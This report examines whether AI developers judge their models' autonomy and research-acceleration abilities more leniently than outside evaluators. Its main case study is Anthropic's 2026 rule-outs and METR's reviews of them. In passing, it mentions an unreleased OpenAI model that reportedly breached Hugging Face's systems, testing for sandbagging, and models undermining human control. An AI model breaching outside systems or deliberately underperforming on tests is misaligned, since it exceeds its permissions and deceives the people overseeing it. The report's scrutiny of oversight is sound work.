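# Do frontier AI developers read evidence about their models' autonomy more leniently than outside evaluators?

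## Who judges evidence of AI autonomy, and what would a lenient reading be?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When they release a new model, they usually publish judgments about whether it has reached certain dangerous levels of ability. Some of these judgments concern autonomy, which covers whether the model can carry out long tasks without human help and whether it can do AI research. The fear about AI research is that systems that speed up their own development could gain abilities faster than people can test and restrain them.

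The developer defines what level of autonomy counts as dangerous, runs most of the tests, holds evidence that nobody else has, and pays for extra safeguards if it finds that its model has reached that level. Outsiders read some of the same evidence and do not always reach the same conclusion. Critics suspect that developers lean towards concluding that their models are not yet dangerous.

### What counts as autonomy evidence

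The most familiar evidence of autonomy comes from task suites, which are fixed sets of problems, mostly in programming or machine learning, that the model attempts by itself and a program scores. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls such tests "scalable evaluations". For each one, OpenAI picks in advance a score that signals possible danger. Slower work, such as trials with human experts, then checks whether the scores mean what they seem to. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, since people may later find better ways of getting work out of the same model. So even after a clean test result, the reader still has to judge how far the model's true ability lies above the measured score.

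A time horizon summarizes a model's results on a set of tasks as one number. Testers time skilled people on each task, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of the model's success rate against the time people took. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%, so a model with an eight-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The tasks need clear scoring rules, which much research work lacks, so two readers can accept the same horizon and still disagree about what the model could do in a laboratory.

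Developers also survey their own staff. They may ask whether the model could replace a junior researcher, or how many times more work people get done with AI help than without it, a ratio called uplift. Staff know a model's everyday failings better than most testers do, but they work for the company whose model release depends on the answer.

Usage data record what the models do inside the company. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported OpenAI's statement that its AI agents do three days' work for every day that its human researchers do. This is direct evidence of how much work AI does, but only indirect evidence of how much faster AI is improving.

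Evidence of autonomy also comes from incidents, in which a model does something that nobody set out to measure. Incidents are hard to dismiss, but it is about as hard to infer a model's level of ability from them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed several of its safety practices in August 2026, partly because one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

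### Frameworks, thresholds and rule-outs

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which abilities would be dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have one. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but lawmakers have since built on them in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

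Each framework contains capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards or reporting. A rule-out is a developer's published conclusion that a model has not reached one. In a typical example from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research. It added that confident rule-outs were becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

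A developer can also leave open whether a model has reached a threshold. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has announced that it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached the more serious of its two danger levels, which is a weaker claim than finding that it has. Treating a model as if it had reached a threshold, when nobody has shown that it has, is called a precautionary classification.

Developers publish their verdicts mainly in system cards, which accompany new models and report their safety tests. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it argues how large the catastrophic risks from its models are. Company executives make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which the leadership can accept or reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide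 whether the risk assessment is adequate.

The frameworks leave these people considerable discretion. OpenAI bases threshold decisions on test scores and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Google acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". None of the three companies gives a number for how sure it must be before concluding that a model has not reached a threshold.

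### The thresholds as worded

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Google's framework dates from April 2026 and OpenAI's from April 2025. All three define danger in AI research by whether AI could replace or greatly assist researchers, and by whether it is speeding up progress.

| Threshold | Doing researchers' work | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
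| Anthropic: automated AI research (either test suffices) | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five | Double the earlier rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, plausibly owing in large part to automated research |
| OpenAI: High self-improvement | An effect "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", against a 2024 baseline | No test |
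| OpenAI: Critical self-improvement (either test suffices) | "A superhuman research-scientist agent" | A new model generation in one fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, for several months running |
| Google: acceleration level 1 | No test | Use of the model has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google: automation level 1 | The model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | No test |

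Anthropic's doubling refers to the acceleration factor, which is how many times faster AI capabilities are improving than in an earlier baseline period. In the company's example, developers in a baseline year use three times as much computing power as the year before and get three times as much out of each unit, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), and "double the rate" means making that gain in one year. Anthropic warns that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity. Researchers who do twice as much work still have to share the same computers for their experiments, so doubling their productivity may yield an acceleration factor well below two.

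The numerical thresholds also differ between companies. A threefold speedup in AI progress, plausibly caused by automation, would comfortably meet Anthropic's test for acceleration but not OpenAI's corresponding test for Critical, which requires a fivefold speedup. Google gives no figure for "substantially", and its phrase "any team" could mean at least one team or every team, which would be very different achievements.

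OpenAI deals separately with Long-range Autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions "without being directed by a human", enough for something like a serious cyberattack. This is a "research category", for which OpenAI has set no High or Critical level. If a model with this ability also rates High or Critical in another area, OpenAI expects to respond with a report on safeguards against the model being misaligned, or pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

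EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had applied these thresholds, rating GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol below High. The thresholds' wording may change soon, since OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework.

### Four kinds of outside reader

Outside evaluators with access, such as METR or Apollo Research, see the most of any outsiders because they test a model directly or read a developer's private evidence. Anthropic's policy has the fullest rules for reviewing private evidence. A reviewer receives the risk report with only the redactions the law requires, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend on Anthropic and similar companies for its survival. Anthropic asks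 whether the report contains enough information, whether the reasoning is sound, which key claims the reviewer disputes, and what would reduce the risk. It does not explicitly ask for a separate verdict on whether the model has crossed the threshold, but a reviewer who disputes Anthropic's conclusion that it hasn't is free to say so.

Anthropic must complete this review only if it has itself concluded that a model crosses the AI research threshold and its public report omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. If a lenient reading leads Anthropic to conclude that a model does not cross the threshold, the review is not automatically required, even though a lenient reading would do the most harm in that case. Anthropic does, however, describe regular outside review as its aim, METR has published reviews of Anthropic's reports, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body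 with a part in the company's governance, can demand a review.

OpenAI's rules are looser. It promises to work with third parties on testing when it judges that a release warrants deeper study and such testing is "available and feasible". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post on the system card for the earlier model GPT-5.5, lists outside testers for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), but none for self-improvement.

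The main government institutes that test models are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They see the model and whatever else the developer agrees to share. According to the same post, both tested GPT-5.5 for cyber risks, and the US center also tested it for biological risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the UK institute as an outside tester of alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) and monitorability (how well overseers can follow what it is doing). The institutes' tests produce measurements, but the developer decides whether those measurements show that a threshold has been crossed.

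Watchdogs are advocacy groups, such as the Midas Project, that use public documents to check developers' conduct. They check whether a company did what its framework promised, such as running the required tests or applying the safeguards its own verdict called for. This doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous, because a company can break a promise about a harmless model or keep every promise about a dangerous one.

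Rating projects, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, grade whole companies against a common list of criteria. They draw mostly on public material, sometimes with a company's answers to a questionnaire. Each grade covers policies, openness and safety work together, so it is quite different from a judgement on whether a particular model has crossed a particular threshold. Independent commentators also work from public material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through OpenAI's system card part by part, including the part on self-improvement.

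Only some outsiders answer the same question as the developer, as METR does when it disputes a rule-out. A poor grade from a rating project needs much more interpretation before it can count as evidence of a lenient reading.

### The probability and the bar

A rule-out is a yes-or-no statement that rests on an uncertain estimate. Suppose a reader of the evidence thinks the model has crossed the threshold with probability *p*. The reader rules this out when *p* < *b*, where *b* is the bar that reader uses.

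Suppose two readers study the same evidence and both put *p* at 30%. One rules out a threshold whenever *p* is below 50%, meaning the model has more likely than not stayed under it. The other rules it out only when *p* is below 5%. The first publishes a rule-out and the second refuses to, only because they disagree about how much risk of being wrong a rule-out may carry.

Where should the bar be? That depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Call *M* the cost of missing a threshold that the model has in fact crossed, and *F* the cost of a false alarm: delay, security spending, lost sales. Ruling the threshold out has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Refusing to has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. The rule-out is the cheaper choice when

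*p* < *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the bar is 50%. If a miss is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, the bar is 5%. A developer bears most of *F* itself, while much of *M* would fall on other people, so it could set a higher bar than the public would choose even if it read every test result correctly. An outsider is tempted to set the bar too low, since false alarms do an outsider very little harm.

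A reader can instead be lenient by giving reassuring evidence more weight when estimating the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose two readers will each rule out a crossing only if its probability is below 5%, and both start at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. They then read a survey in which most of the company's researchers say the model could not replace them. The first reader takes the answers at face value and considers them eight times as likely if the model has not crossed the threshold as if it has. That lowers the odds to 1 to 32, a probability of about 3%, so this reader rules out a crossing. The second reader suspects that researchers would answer this way almost regardless of the truth, and considers the answers only 1.25 times as likely if the model has not crossed. That lowers the odds only to 1 to 5, or about 17%, so this reader does not rule it out.

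A lenient reading is one that reaches a rule-out where another reader, applying the same threshold to the same evidence, would not. This definition is comparative, so it leaves open which reader is right, and it may well be the lenient one. It also covers both sources of leniency, and a published verdict is seldom enough to tell them apart, because a rule-out alone shows only that *p* was below *b*.

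Sometimes the threshold itself sets part of the standard of evidence. Google has a lower threshold for models that might evade oversight, which applies when Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". A modest probability is enough to trigger it. Anthropic's acceleration test likewise requires only that it be "plausible" that automation explains much of the speed-up. Different readers can take phrases like these to mean quite different probabilities.

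### Disagreements that only look like leniency

A developer that announces "not yet" and an outsider who objects may be arguing about something else entirely.

Two readers may disagree because they have different wordings of the threshold in mind. Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from April, progress had to be double the rate the company would expect if AI contributed little to research. By version 3.4, in July, it also had to be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic had seen without much help from AI. If the expected rate were 10 points a year on an index of ability, the fastest earlier rate 13, and current progress 22, progress would meet the April threshold of 20 but not the July threshold of 26. Readers using different versions could therefore agree on every figure and its cause and still reach opposite verdicts. Anthropic also changed a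 second condition, from a trend that "could" lead to even greater acceleration to one that "seems likely" to. Both changes make the threshold harder to reach. Whether Anthropic was lenient in rewriting its rules is a separate question from whether it reads the evidence leniently.

An earlier edition, version 3.0, was ambiguous in a different way. It referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic explained in April that it meant twice the progress. A reader who thought it meant productivity, and saw researchers getting twice as much done, would have thought the company was overlooking its own data.

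The two sides may also disagree because they have seen different evidence. This is a particular problem for AI research thresholds, because so much of the relevant evidence is inside the company. Google says it does not expect any other group to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may judge these thresholds partly by its own record of speeding up that research. Private evidence can reassure a developer if it shows that projects still stall without human judgement, which an outsider who sees only rising test scores would not know. It can also give a developer reasons for alarm that outsiders lack, for example if its agents are doing most of the work. To show leniency, one would have to show that an outsider with all of the developer's evidence would still reject its conclusion that the model is below the threshold.

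A reviewer can criticize a developer's argument and still agree with its conclusion. Suppose a developer puts the probability that its model crosses an autonomy threshold at 2%, and anything below 5% counts as ruling it out. A reviewer finds that half of the supporting tests are worthless, discards them, and arrives at 4%. The criticism may be severe and justified, and the developer may deserve blame for poor work, but both still rule out a crossing. So even when an outside review consists mostly of complaints, nobody should count it as a disagreement without checking what the reviewer concluded.

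Finally, a critic may find a developer's safeguards too weak while accepting its verdict on every model, so a dispute about safeguards is not evidence of a lenient reading. Under OpenAI's framework, the High level for self-improvement calls for stronger security, and the Critical level calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company has never defined what would be adequate. Google recommends exceptionally strong security for models at its automation level, but stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt it. Anthropic separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for all developers, and does not promise to follow the recommendations alone.

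Safeguards can still influence verdicts indirectly. The more a company must give up when its model crosses a threshold, the larger its loss *F* from a false alarm, and the more evidence it is in the company's interest to require before concluding that the model has crossed. Halting development is about the largest loss a threshold could trigger. A company can more easily give an honest verdict when less depends on it. Anthropic weakened the link between safeguards and verdicts in February 2026, when it published an analysis of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, even though it had concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold that would have required one.

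### When leniency is systematic

The suspicion about AI developers is that they are systematically lenient. One lenient reading does little to show this, because the developer may have misjudged a single survey or the outside evaluator may have been wrong. Showing it would take more than a handful of disagreements.

To count as lenient, developers' errors have to run mostly in one direction. If developers sometimes rule out thresholds that outsiders would not, and about as often declare thresholds crossed when outsiders think the model weaker, their readings are noisy but not biased. The pattern also has to hold across models and companies, because five lenient readings by one developer might come from one overconfident team or from a flawed test that the team kept using.

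Above all, the leniency must depend on who is reading. If developers, METR and the government institutes all trusted the same misleading task suite, they would all underrate the models. That would be a serious failure, but comparing developers with outsiders would not detect it. A consistent gap between the two groups would not prove that developers are lenient either, because outsiders who lean towards alarm would produce the same gap. The ideal experiment would give readers inside and outside the company the same complete file, the same wording of the threshold and the same stated bar, and preferably hide whose model it was. People who work with the model every day would soon recognise it, so any real comparison will be less controlled, and no statistical test can fully correct for pairs of readings that differed in their evidence or their question from the start.

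## Did the evidence support Anthropic's February 2026 rule-out?

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do the whole job of even an entry-level researcher, and that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. METR reviewed the conclusion about risk, with access to some of Anthropic's private evidence, and agreed with it in May. But METR judged that the evidence in Anthropic's report was too weak to establish that conclusion.

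Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives the verdict on the model's ability. A model crossed the threshold then in force, called AI R&D-4 (for research and development), if it could "fully automate" the job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the verdict on risk, and is the first under version 3.0 of the company's policy. That version sets out a much higher level of ability, at which models could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. This is why Anthropic could place Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" in one document and call it "far from" automating research in the other. Anthropic used much the same evidence for both verdicts, because a model that cannot do a junior researcher's job cannot do the work of a whole research team.

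### Tests the model had outgrown

Anthropic had designed its automated tests to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. A model that fails at short, well-defined research tasks surely cannot do a researcher's job, so a low score would be enough to rule it out. High scores would leave the question open, because the job also includes long and vaguely defined work. Opus 4.6 scored high on most of the tests.

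One task was to speed up a kernel, a small routine that does heavy calculations for an AI model. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work, and 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold. Opus 4.6 also made a program for training a small language model run 34 times faster, and a fourfold speedup was enough to pass. On a set of scaled-down research projects, Anthropic was confident that any score below 0.6 would rule out the model having reached the threshold, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61.

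The model missed the expert standard on the hardest version of a forecasting task. When it had to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, it passed 66% of the complex tests, against a pass mark of 90%. But Anthropic decided that the evaluations as a group were saturated, meaning that scores were too high to rule anything out, and said it would probably stop using them.

The kernel result also suggested that ordinary test scores understated the model's ability, because a better scaffold had more than doubled its performance. Anthropic called its case for a rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and based it mainly on a survey of its own staff.

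### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with better scaffolding and tools. An answer counted as a yes only if it put the probability above 50%. Asking about the next three months was more cautious than asking about the model as it stood, because it made a yes easier to give.

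Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users. This time Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles because, it said, heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. It admitted that light users may not know what the model can do. Some of the use that staff described involved versions earlier than the final one.

Eleven people answered that replacement was unlikely within three months. Three thought it likely with the improvements, and two thought the model could already do it with existing tools. So five of the 16 at first disagreed with the verdict Anthropic later published.

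Anthropic then contacted all five. It had some reason to, because several had given answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic says each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The company reported the result as none out of 16.

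That count was wrong by at least one. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic believes this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but then their answer to the actual question is missing, and Anthropic counted it as a no. METR corrected the count to 15 people who put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one who did not directly answer.

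The follow-up could also have skewed the result without any pressure on respondents, because Anthropic rechecked only the alarming answers. Suppose that 12 of 16 people think replacement unlikely and four think it likely, and that a quarter of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. Six people then tick "likely", three of them by mistake, while one person who thinks it likely ticks "unlikely". If the company questions only the six, it corrects three mistakes but misses the fourth, and ends up with three "likely" answers when the true number is four.

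METR had a different worry about the follow-up, that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than on a form. It saw only summaries of the conversations, but nothing in them suggested strong pressure, and it rated the problem as minor.

METR considered the answer options a more serious flaw. The lowest probability staff could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to pick the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. If all sixteen had believed the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have truthfully reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting staff enter any percentage.

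The sample was also small. Even if the sixteen had been randomly selected from technical staff and all had said no, up to about 17% of technical staff could still have said yes (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would count against a rule-out. It wrote only that a model over the threshold should receive "many" of them, across most or all areas of the company's work, so it is unclear whether five out of sixteen was enough.

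The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is the next of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels). Staff read in the opening line that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in ASL-4". The key question was in a table whose label referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rates these as minor issues and recommends more neutral wording.

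METR doubted that staff could answer such a question well even on a perfect form, because its own trial of developers' productivity had shown that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical of forecasts about what a model that people had hardly used could do with better tools. The staff's estimates of uplift ranged from 30% to 700% more work, with a median of 100%.

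Some of the best evidence against full automation came from outside the yes-or-no count. Staff said the model lost track of large codebases, was slow to revise a plan when it learned something new, and could not manage a week of loosely defined work by itself. Anthropic also examined how staff used the model and found a "significant number" of real research tasks that it had failed to complete but that entry-level researchers would have found straightforward. Full automation means doing essentially the whole job, so easy tasks that the model cannot do are much more direct evidence than a vote on a forecast. Yet Anthropic gave these failed tasks one short paragraph, and did not say how many there were or describe any of them.

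However, some respondents thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job, and reported that with some human help it sometimes finished a junior researcher's week-long task in less than a day.

### METR's ratings

METR began its review on 6 March. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the risk report and some results from monitoring for faster AI progress. METR could also use material from its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for which it had read an unredacted report. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

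METR picked out five main claims in Anthropic's report and rated the reasoning and information given for each. A "significant" issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the report's key conclusion. METR found no "critical" issues, which would have made it disagree with that conclusion.

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | METR's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
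| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident that the model lacks this ability, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

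METR accepted that the model could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but it was not convinced that the low risk followed from the model's limits. It did not separately rate the system card's claim about replacing an entry-level researcher.

These ratings come from an updated review, in which METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the miscounted answer and restore a word missing from the risk report. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements in scaffolding and tools, but the report left out "modest", which made it seem that staff had ruled out more than they did. Some respondents thought that Opus 4.6 could do the job with sufficiently powerful tools, as Anthropic had acknowledged in the system card.

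METR also published its original review, which assesses the report as Anthropic first issued it, and recommended that readers use that review. In that review, METR rated the miscounted answer as a significant problem with the information. It expected Anthropic to revise the report and promised another review if the revision materially changed its opinions. Anthropic's policy log, last updated on 26 May, has no entry for a revised report, but the log mainly covers changes to the policy itself.

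Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would "likely disagree" that the risk was very low. Anthropic's private material brought METR somewhat closer to agreement. This material included examples of the model's mistakes, an analysis of internal use, and results on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. METR still needed evidence from outside Anthropic. It cited its own test results and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

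METR's measurements were inconclusive. AIgazine reported METR's estimate that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours on software tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The central figure is about two working days, which fits the staff's remarks about week-long tasks, but the top of the interval is more than two working weeks. Even a 98-hour horizon would not show that a model could replace a researcher, because the model could still fail half the time on tasks of that length, and those tasks are tidier than most research.

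The lack of public reports is probably stronger evidence. Many companies could use the model and would have saved money by replacing researchers with it, and a success on that scale would have been hard to hide. But outsiders would be less likely to hear about automation inside Anthropic. Months of harmless use can also show that releasing a model was safe, but a developer has to decide whether to release it before that evidence exists.

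Zvi Mowshowitz, working from public documents, came to a similar view. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, but that the system for making this decision "has broken down". He was alarmed that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey to go ahead after its tests stopped working. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he agreed that the model could not yet automate research, but complained that the company's assessments now rested on "vibes".

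### Speeding up research without automating it

METR was not convinced that limited ability meant low risk, partly because research can become much faster long before AI can do all of it. In its example, AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people still choose the overall direction. Progress could then speed up massively and bring many of the dangers that Anthropic associates with full automation.

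Surveyed staff could correctly say that a model cannot replace a junior researcher even if it greatly speeds up research. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours. A model can do 80 hours' worth of the work in eight hours but fails at the rest, including some tasks that any junior researcher could do. People spend 20 hours on the rest, so the project takes 28 hours and goes about 3.6 times faster. Overall AI progress would speed up by less, because experiments also need computing time, but the survey answers would not show how much less.

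This gap was harder to excuse because the level of ability in Anthropic's own industry-wide recommendations includes models that "otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, even without fully automating it. In the risk report, Anthropic argued mainly that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, then concluded that its models did not meet that level. Its only direct evidence about acceleration came from charts of how quickly its models were improving. Its best estimate was that progress had been "relatively steady" for about a year, but it had "low confidence" in this and described the work as early-stage. METR recommended tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency and in spending on AI research.

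Mowshowitz objected to the threshold itself, which was two years of AI progress compressed into one. He wanted another threshold between that and what Opus 4.6 could already do.

METR also questioned Anthropic's use of AI research as an early proxy for research in general. If AI automated some other dangerous field first, such as cyberweapons, a survey of AI researchers would give no warning. METR thought AI research would probably be automated first, but that Anthropic should have argued for this, ideally by comparing how models perform against experts in several fields. METR did not investigate the point in depth because it lacked expertise in some of those fields.

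### A low bar, a low probability or a poor argument?

Each survey respondent could say the model did not meet the threshold while believing there was an almost 50% chance that it did, and no number of such answers can establish that a risk is very low. Yet Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", the most confident rating in the risk report. It rated the risks from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible".

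This does not mean that Anthropic's leaders would have accepted a 49% chance. They had other evidence and their own experience of the model, and they never published the probability they had in mind or how high it would have had to be for them not to rule out the risk. There is also little sign that their estimate was too low, since METR, with more evidence and a few months of hindsight, also considered the risk very low.

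The case therefore looks mostly like a poor argument for a correct verdict. Whether Anthropic also read the evidence leniently depends on what evidence METR is assumed to have had. METR agreed with the rule-out given everything available by May, but it would probably have refused to make the same rule-out from Anthropic's report alone, which would make Anthropic's reading the more lenient one. However, METR never had to carry out a review without the outside evidence. It said that in such a review it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical only if the answers had not been good enough. If Anthropic had provided a detailed list of the easy tasks that Opus 4.6 kept failing, METR might have agreed without the months of public use.

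The flaws in the survey suggest leniency more strongly than the verdict does, because nearly all of them favoured a rule-out. Anthropic rechecked only the alarming answers, counted a missing answer as a no, left out the word "modest" and told staff what it did not expect to see. Carelessness alone should produce some errors in the other direction. However, a reviewer checking a rule-out tends to look for reasons to doubt it, and has less reason to list the places where the developer was stricter than necessary. Anthropic was stricter than necessary when it asked about the next three months, and when it published a sabotage report that its rules did not require.

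## Had Anthropic crossed its own research-acceleration threshold by summer 2026?

In its May review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had not accounted for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. By August 2026 Anthropic was estimating the acceleration directly, and its central estimate was just below its threshold. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and added in a private version that it might plausibly have exceeded that factor. METR read the private version and concluded in November that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low.

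### Double the fastest earlier rate

Only the acceleration test in Anthropic's threshold matters here, because nobody in this dispute argued that models could replace its whole research staff. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the July 2026 wording. For the test to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

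For Opus 4.6 in February, the threshold was still the ability to do a junior researcher's whole job. The doubling test then replaced it. The baseline for doubling was at first the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and from July it was the fastest rate Anthropic had seen. Anthropic disclosed the updated threshold in the list of policy changes at the front of its August report.

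The word "plausible" applies only to the cause. Anthropic must observe or expect the doubling itself, so if it thinks a doubling is possible but unlikely, it has not met the test as worded.

### The public and private versions

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering February to July. It raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" in February to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post from the following day, describes the company as having "noticeably less conviction" in this rating because its models had saturated its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases. Anthropic still did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

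*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public version with the private one that METR had received. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version included the verdict but not this qualification.

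METR also used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, or a rate 97% faster than before. METR suggested that Anthropic could have informed readers better by describing the result as roughly two instead of less than two.

Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. If estimates of this kind have a standard error of 0.3 and are as likely to be too high as too low, a central figure of 1.97 means there is about a 46% chance that the true factor is above 2. Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high, so it would have put the chance lower, perhaps at a third. But someone who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have thought the chance was close to zero.

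The result is so close to the threshold that the choice of baseline can also determine whether Anthropic crossed it. Suppose METR's 1.97 compares current progress with the fastest earlier rate, as the July wording requires. If the rate Anthropic would have expected without AI was 2% lower than that, the same progress would come to 2.01 under the April wording, and Anthropic would have crossed the threshold. If the 1.97 instead compares progress with an average earlier rate, the factor under the July wording would be lower than 1.97, and the case that Anthropic had crossed would be weaker.

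In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic "had crossed their early warning threshold" by then. These conclusions are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger is large.

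METR's view was therefore very close to what Anthropic had written privately. Both thought it plausible that progress had doubled, and neither said that it definitely had. They seem to have differed mainly over what to tell the public when the evidence could not settle the question. Anthropic's public statement fits a policy of announcing "not yet" whenever a crossing seems less likely than not, but not a policy of announcing it only when the probability of a crossing is below 5%.

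### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had seen the private report as part of a larger study, which it published on the same day as its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In that study, METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October, three months after the date the review covers.

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also lists staff surveys. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had declined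 a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. Brinsa reports that the access still went beyond what METR had expected. METR did not try out the unreleased models, and had not asked to. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it.

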